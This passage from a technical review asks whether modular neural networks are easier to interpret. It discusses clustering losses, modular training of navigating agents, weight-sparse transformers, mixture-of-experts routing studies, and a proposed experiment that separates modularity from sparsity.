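| Modules among hidden units, from the eigenvalues | 2 | 1 |
| Specialisation $M$ of the weights into the hidden units | 0 | 1 |

The two networks have the same $Q$ because one graph is the mirror image of the other. The eigenvalue method groups units by their inputs, so it finds two modules in the first network. $M$ depends on which outputs a weight affects, so only the second network scores as specialised. Researchers found the same difference between what drives a unit and what it affects when they clustered the units of networks that read digits.

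Qian and colleagues found that an L1 penalty made their networks sparse but did not produce clear modules, whereas Shi and colleagues found that it made weights specialise. Differences in both the tasks and the measures help explain this apparent conflict. An L1 penalty can set all of a unit's incoming weights to zero, and the eigenvalue method cannot scale a vector of zeros to length 1. Qian and colleagues report unstable eigenvalues for these networks. The missing jump in the eigenvalues therefore does not show that the surviving units mixed the four functions. Silencing those units and checking each output would be a better test.

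## Is a more modular network easier to interpret?

Several teams have trained networks to be modular, hoping to make them easier to understand. In some of these networks, each behaviour uses fewer weights, and people can predict what will fail when they disable a module. But modular training also removes many connections, and sparse networks show similar benefits even when their training does not reward modularity. The experiments so far do not show how much of the benefit comes from modularity and how much from sparsity.

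### Measuring ease of interpretation

One measure of interpretability is the size of the circuit behind a behaviour. A program deletes connections one at a time, restores any that the behaviour needs, and counts what remains. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) defines effective circuit size as the number of parameters in the circuit divided by the number in the whole network. A smaller circuit leaves less to examine, but separate modules lower this ratio almost by definition. Suppose each of the two image classifiers stored in one file, described earlier, needs 20 per cent of its own parameters to recognise a dog. Each circuit is then only 10 per cent of the merged file, although neither has become simpler.

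Researchers can also ask whether the parts of a network match things that people can name. Hod and colleagues include this in their definition of local specialisation, which requires particular groups of neurons to perform sub-tasks that a person can understand. A network that is specialised in this sense is therefore interpretable to some degree by definition. A more independent test is to describe a part in writing and check whether a reader can use the description to predict when the part will be active.

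Predicting the effect of an intervention is closer to the purpose of interpretability. Some of these predictions also follow from the definition of modularity. In a perfectly modular network, anyone could predict that ablating one module won't harm the other modules' tasks, but predicting which task will fail, and how, requires knowing what the module does.

Of the measures of interpretability, human performance overlaps least with the definition of modularity. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) reports three experiments on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 393 people who passed the attention checks. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated one part of the network and nine that did not, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. The part was a single neuron for some participants and a direction that combines the neurons of a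 layer for others. People did better with the directions in all three experiments, especially in deep layers. The researchers call the task only a loose proxy for interpretability, since someone can match pictures without understanding what the network does with them. All the parts came from one network, so the results cannot show whether modular networks are easier to understand than others.

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, survey language models designed to be interpretable. They conclude that most evaluations rely on proxies such as sparsity and modularity, which "do not reliably reflect human interpretability". A study that measures interpretability by modularity cannot test whether modularity makes a network easier to interpret.

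### Training a network to form clusters

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* had already described training layered networks for a low n-cut with little loss of accuracy. In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) tested whether such training makes networks easier to interpret. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an added "enmeshment loss" that penalises connections between clusters. They reported that the clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the ten classes.

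The 2025 paper extends the method to more networks and measures how clustered a layer is by

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

$C$ is the share of the squared weights that lie inside clusters. Training minimises the usual loss minus $\lambda C$, where $\lambda$ sets how much clustering matters. The clusters are arbitrary. In a layer of 64 units with four clusters, the first 16 units form one cluster, the next 16 another, and so on. Training then has to arrange the computation to fit these clusters. The team also tried starting from clusters found by an algorithm, but the advantage disappeared during training.

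Without the clusterability loss, the networks were barely clustered. The best split of the CIFAR-10 network into two clusters had a $C$ of 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, a split into four had a $C$ of 0.24, slightly below the chance level of 0.25. Two epochs of further training with the loss raised this to 0.97.

The clusters are less separate than a score of 0.97 suggests, because the score uses squared weights, which gives small weights very little influence. Four equal clusters have three times as many weights between them as inside them. If all weights inside clusters have one size and all weights between clusters another, a score of 0.97 means the inside weights are about nine times as large, and a quarter of the total connection strength still runs between clusters. As with the n-cut, rescaling units can also improve the score without changing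 what the network computes.

The team tested small networks on digits and photographs, a one-layer transformer on arithmetic, and the language models GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m. They say performance did not fall on the tasks they studied, but they don't quantify any loss of accuracy. The arithmetic transformer solved its task completely with every component fully clustered. For GPT-2 small, they measured how clustered each layer could become before performance began to fall, so that result could not show a loss. In a later version of the paper, a modular form of Google's language model Gemma performed worse than the ordinary model.

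### From specialised clusters to smaller circuits

To find out what each cluster did, the team ran the CIFAR-10 network with only that cluster switched on, and then with only that cluster switched off. The first test shows whether a cluster is sufficient to recognise a class, and the second whether it is necessary. One cluster was both necessary and sufficient for deer, and another for trucks. A third mainly recognised ships but also helped with aeroplanes and birds, and the team suggests this is because all three have a pointed front. Since such explanations are easy to think of afterwards, a better test would be to predict how the cluster responds to other pointed objects.

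The result for GPT-2 small was less clear. The team divided its MLPs into four clusters and tested the model with only one cluster on at a time, using examples it normally got right. In the ordinary model, no single cluster was enough for about 30 per cent of the examples, compared with about 1 per cent in the modular model. The paper describes these examples as relying on all four clusters, but the calculation it reports shows only that they need more than one. The modular model also had more examples that three different clusters could each handle alone. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because clusters that can each handle the same example either duplicate one another or contribute little to that prediction.

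In the later version of the paper, Golechha and colleagues drop the claim about specialisation. They conclude that clustered models form smaller circuits but do not specialise more by task. Smaller circuits help interpretability only by leaving fewer weights to examine. If the clusters had separate functions, people could also name each one by what it does.

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had 61.25 per cent more parameters on average than the clustered network's, so clustering made the circuits about 38 per cent smaller. Some of this reduction could be because the clustered network has fewer connections. The later version checks for this, but it counts only 1,024 weights between clusters. A 64-by-64 layer with four equal clusters has 1,024 weights inside the clusters and 3,072 between them, so modular training could remove three times as many weights as the check allows for.

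The arrangement of the remaining weights could matter even more, as the team's digit reader shows. It has 784 inputs, two middle layers of 64 units and ten outputs, with 54,912 weights in total. Suppose that recognising one digit depends on 16 units in the second middle layer. These are the largest circuits possible before any further pruning:

| Connections between the middle layers | Largest circuit for the digit |
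|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 93% of the network |
| 1,024, chosen at random | 91% |
| 1,024, all inside four clusters | 23% |

With random connections, each of the 16 units keeps about 16 inputs, but together they take input from nearly every unit in the previous layer. With clusters, they take input from only 16 units in total, and computing the digit's output takes only a quarter of the weights from the image. The two networks are equally sparse, so the difference comes entirely from modularity.

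However, this advantage depends on specialisation. If recognising the digit required units from all four clusters, the circuit could again include 93 per cent of the network. Since the later version found no extra specialisation, specialisation may not explain the smaller circuits on CIFAR-10. Comparing the network with an equally sparse one trained without clusters would help identify the cause.

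The paper also gives a theoretical argument for clustering. A layer of $n$ units can hold roughly $e^{cn}$ directions that are nearly at right angles, where $c$ depends on how much overlap is acceptable. Four separate modules can hold only about $4e^{cn/4}$. If $cn$ is 8, the number falls from about 3,000 to 30. The team argues that this makes the search for meaningful directions much easier. But these are estimates of how many features a layer could represent, and the task may need more than the modules can hold. Some of the reduction could therefore limit what the network can do.

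### Modules in agents that navigate

In 2023, Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark introduced brain-inspired modular training. It gives each neuron a position, penalises long connections more than short ones, and periodically swaps neurons to shorten the strongest connections. They aimed to make diagrams of networks easier to read, and the method revealed structure in small networks that had learned tasks such as computing mathematical formulas.

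*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* extends this method to the navigating agents described earlier, and adds a way to find the modules and check what they do. The agents move around small grids, looking for a key or avoiding moving obstacles. The connection cost is

$$L_{cc}=\lambda\sum_{i,j}\log\big((d_{ij}-d_s)\,|w_{ij}|+1\big)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two neurons and $d_s$ adjusts how much distance matters. Like the penalty on square roots described earlier, this cost favours a few strong connections over many weak ones.

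The researchers look for modules with the Louvain algorithm, a fast greedy search for a high Q. Louvain alone tended to split modules between layers, so they added a step that merges neighbouring modules to form ones that have few outside connections and also match groups of neurons with correlated activity. Because the search itself partly produces this agreement between wiring and activity, the interventions that follow are more important.

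The researchers disabled a module by setting all its weights to −50. This reduced forward and backward moves by 83 per cent in one agent, and up and down moves by 95 per cent in another. In an agent trained with a weaker connection cost, disabling one module reduced vertical moves by 91 per cent, but disabling the other reduced horizontal moves by only 42 per cent. In the agents that had to avoid obstacles, disabling a module lowered the overall success rate without raising the share of moves that ended in failure, so the remaining modules still produced sensible moves.

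The researchers also reversed the sign of every weight in a module. In the second of these agents, up and down moves normally led to 37 successes for every failure. The ratio fell to 9 to 1 when they disabled the vertical module, and reversing its signs led to 103 failures for every success. Someone who knew only that the module controlled vertical movement could have predicted that disabling it would mostly stop those moves and that reversing it would make them go wrong. This predictability is better evidence of interpretability than a small circuit, although the tasks are very simple and the researchers did not ask other people to make the predictions.

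When modules appeared, the agents' success rates had fallen by 11.4 and 12.5 per cent in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8 per cent in the key task. The networks had also lost between 89 and 96.5 per cent of their parameters, so they might have been just as easy to understand without modules, because they were small.

An agent trained to play Pong supports this second explanation. Its network formed a single module, because the game requires movement in only one direction, but it had so few connections left that the researchers could see that the agent relied heavily on the position of its opponent's paddle. The opponent always followed the ball, so the agent would have been vulnerable to an opponent with another strategy. When the researchers retrained the agent without that input, its performance fell only slightly.

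The researchers also trained agents without the distance term or without neuron swapping, and these agents were less modular. Repeating the interventions on those networks, with the same number of parameters, would show whether modules make a network easier to interpret than sparsity alone does.

### Sparsity without a reward for modules

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* is the strongest evidence that sparsity alone could make a network easier to interpret. The researchers trained transformers with the vast majority of weights forced to be exactly zero, but did not reward groups of units for staying separate. They then pruned these models, and ordinary models that predicted text about equally well, to the smallest circuit that could perform a simple task. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

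Disabling only a task's circuit severely impaired performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Many of their neurons corresponded to recognisable concepts, and the researchers say that some whole circuits could fit on a whiteboard. This is stronger evidence of interpretability than the circuits' size, which the team partly equates with interpretability. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* labels one graph's axis "Pruned circuit size (interpretability)".

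*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This difference appears at the level of single weights, which are smaller than any module, so it is hard to attribute to modules.

The factor of 16 is much larger than the factor of 1.6 for the clustered CIFAR-10 network, but the two results come from different networks, tasks and pruning methods. A circuit's small size is also weak evidence of how separate it is from other circuits. Twenty circuits of ten neurons each could all run through the same two neurons. Each circuit would be easy to draw, but damage to either shared neuron could affect all twenty tasks.

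These results also don't show that the sparse models lack modules. Sparsity can make a network more modular, as in the experiments on tasks that share hidden layers, and penalising connections between clusters makes a network sparser. Rearranging the surviving connections to break up the modules would make the network harder to interpret if modularity mattered, but not if only the total number of connections did.

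Sparser weights make models more interpretable but less capable, and the team describes such models as "extremely expensive to train and deploy". They therefore doubt that anyone will train the most advanced models this way. They can also train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between the two, so that people might use the sparse model to understand the dense one.

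A network may contain a small circuit without either kind of training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether a language model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. Controlling a behaviour is easier than explaining it, but the result gives researchers a short list of neurons to study.

### Do built-in modules have names?

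Mixture-of-experts models contain modules by design. Each layer has several separate MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, each of the 24 layers has 32 experts and uses four per token. Experts in the same layer have no direct connections to one another, so they are better separated than the clusters researchers find in ordinary networks. If separation made modules easy to understand, we might expect each expert to have a recognisable subject, such as medicine or mathematics.

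In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b and the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in each model's activity and, for each expert, picked the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and a program sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject should have all its features in one cluster, while 20 randomly assigned features would fall into about 16.6 clusters. The experts' features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

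Experts are therefore more coherent than chance, but their coherence is only about a third of the way from random to that of a single subject. One expert responded both to instructions in the programming language C and to words for herbs and spices. Another responded to both medical conditions and electronic components.

The test may overstate how much each expert mixes subjects. A broad subject such as medicine could span several of the 50 clusters, so even an expert that handles only medicine might score above 1. The researchers also assigned each feature to at most one expert. The router always chooses several experts at once, so some may share a subject, and this rule would then split that subject's features among them. Both problems would raise the count, though probably not enough to explain such unrelated pairs of topics.

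Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixture. Topics that rarely appear together, such as herbs and C code, can share an expert without interfering. Training also encourages the router to use all the experts about equally, so if a batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each one over many experts. Neither effect encourages modules that people can name, and efficient training may work against them.

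An expert without a single subject can still have a useful description. The researchers gave a language model examples of an expert's 45 most predictive features and had it write one combined explanation. A second language model then used this to predict, for new passages, whether the router had chosen the expert. They scored the predictions by

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of "yes" answers that are correct and $R$ is the share of true cases that get a "yes". The average was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Lists of the tokens that most often reached each expert scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always answering "yes" would score 0.26. In a small check with people, they agreed with the language model about as often as with one another. The explanations are informative but far from complete. In one set of tests on gpt-oss-20b, fewer than half of the "yes" answers were correct.

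Other researchers have obtained more encouraging scores, above 0.8 for most experts. But half of their test passages were true cases, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. They also drew the passages from those that activated the experts most strongly, which may be the easiest to explain.

All these tests examine what activates an expert, not what the expert affects. An expert might perform one operation on inputs that people would consider unrelated. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether the router groups text by topic or by the processing it needs. If the router groups text by processing, the experts could have clearer functions than their inputs suggest.

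### Useful modules and readable features

A module can be useful even if nobody can say what it does. Lasy and colleagues cite teams that removed half of a model's experts while keeping most of its ability to write code, or switched its refusal of unsafe requests on and off by disabling a few experts. Finding such experts narrows the search for the parts of a model behind a behaviour, and lets people change that behaviour without retraining the whole model. These results show that an expert contributes to one behaviour, but the same expert may contribute to many others.

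Size is another obstacle. If the 20 billion parameters of gpt-oss-20b were all in its 768 experts, each would have about 26 million. Knowing which expert to study rules out most of the model, but that expert is still far larger than any network people have understood weight by weight. Smaller modules may be easier to interpret, and Lasy and colleagues cite evidence that experts become more interpretable when a model has many more of them.

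People can also understand a network that has no obvious modules. A one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113 represents the numbers as waves with a few frequencies. Researchers had worked this out in an ordinary network before Golechha and colleagues trained a fully clustered version. The clustered network showed the same pattern of frequencies, which suggests it learned the same algorithm. Clustering may have made the algorithm easier to trace, but the team did not measure how much effort it saved.

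Each frequency in such a network is a natural candidate for a module, because the computations for different frequencies should interact little. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) tested this by expressing the network's activity in new directions, drawing a graph of how these directions interact, and searching the graph for modules. The modules sometimes matched the frequencies, "but not reliably". The researchers hand-picked the clearest example, and had to adjust the search to favour larger modules to get it. So when a search fails to find modules, the network may still have parts that a person could understand.

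### A test that separates modularity from sparsity

None of these studies correlates a modularity score with an interpretability score across many networks. The study of navigating agents comes closest, with ten networks at each strength of the connection cost. It compares modularity with task success, but checks what the modules do in only a few example networks.

A simple correlation could be misleading, because sparsity may affect both scores. If $r_{MI}$ is the correlation between modularity and interpretability, and $r_{MS}$ and $r_{IS}$ are their correlations with sparsity, the correlation that remains after allowing for sparsity is

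$$r_{MI\cdot S}=\frac{r_{MI}-r_{MS}\,r_{IS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{MS}^2)(1-r_{IS}^2)}}$$

If modularity has a correlation of 0.8 with sparsity, and interpretability has one of 0.7, then a correlation of 0.56 between modularity and interpretability falls to zero after controlling for sparsity.

An experiment could avoid this problem by fixing the number of connections. Researchers would start with a sparse wiring diagram divided into clear modules. They would make several copies and swap the ends of connections between the same two layers, changing a few connections in one copy and nearly all in another. More swaps would lower modularity without changing how many connections each unit has, as in the null models biologists use. The researchers would train each network to the same accuracy with its wiring fixed, then measure its modularity again in case training had left some connections too weak to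 matter. They should include tasks with and without separable parts, because modules might help only if they match the task.

People who did not know which kind of network they had would then study each one for a fixed time with the same tools. Their score would measure how well they predicted the network's outputs on new inputs and the effects of ablating parts they had not yet tested. Most of the ablated parts should matter for the task being tested. Otherwise, participants could score well on modular networks by guessing that an ablation would have no effect.

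The sample size is the number of networks, so having hundreds of participants study one network would not help. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80 per cent probability takes about 85 networks. That is feasible for networks as small as the digit readers, and language models could do some of the participants' work if people checked a sample of the models' predictions.
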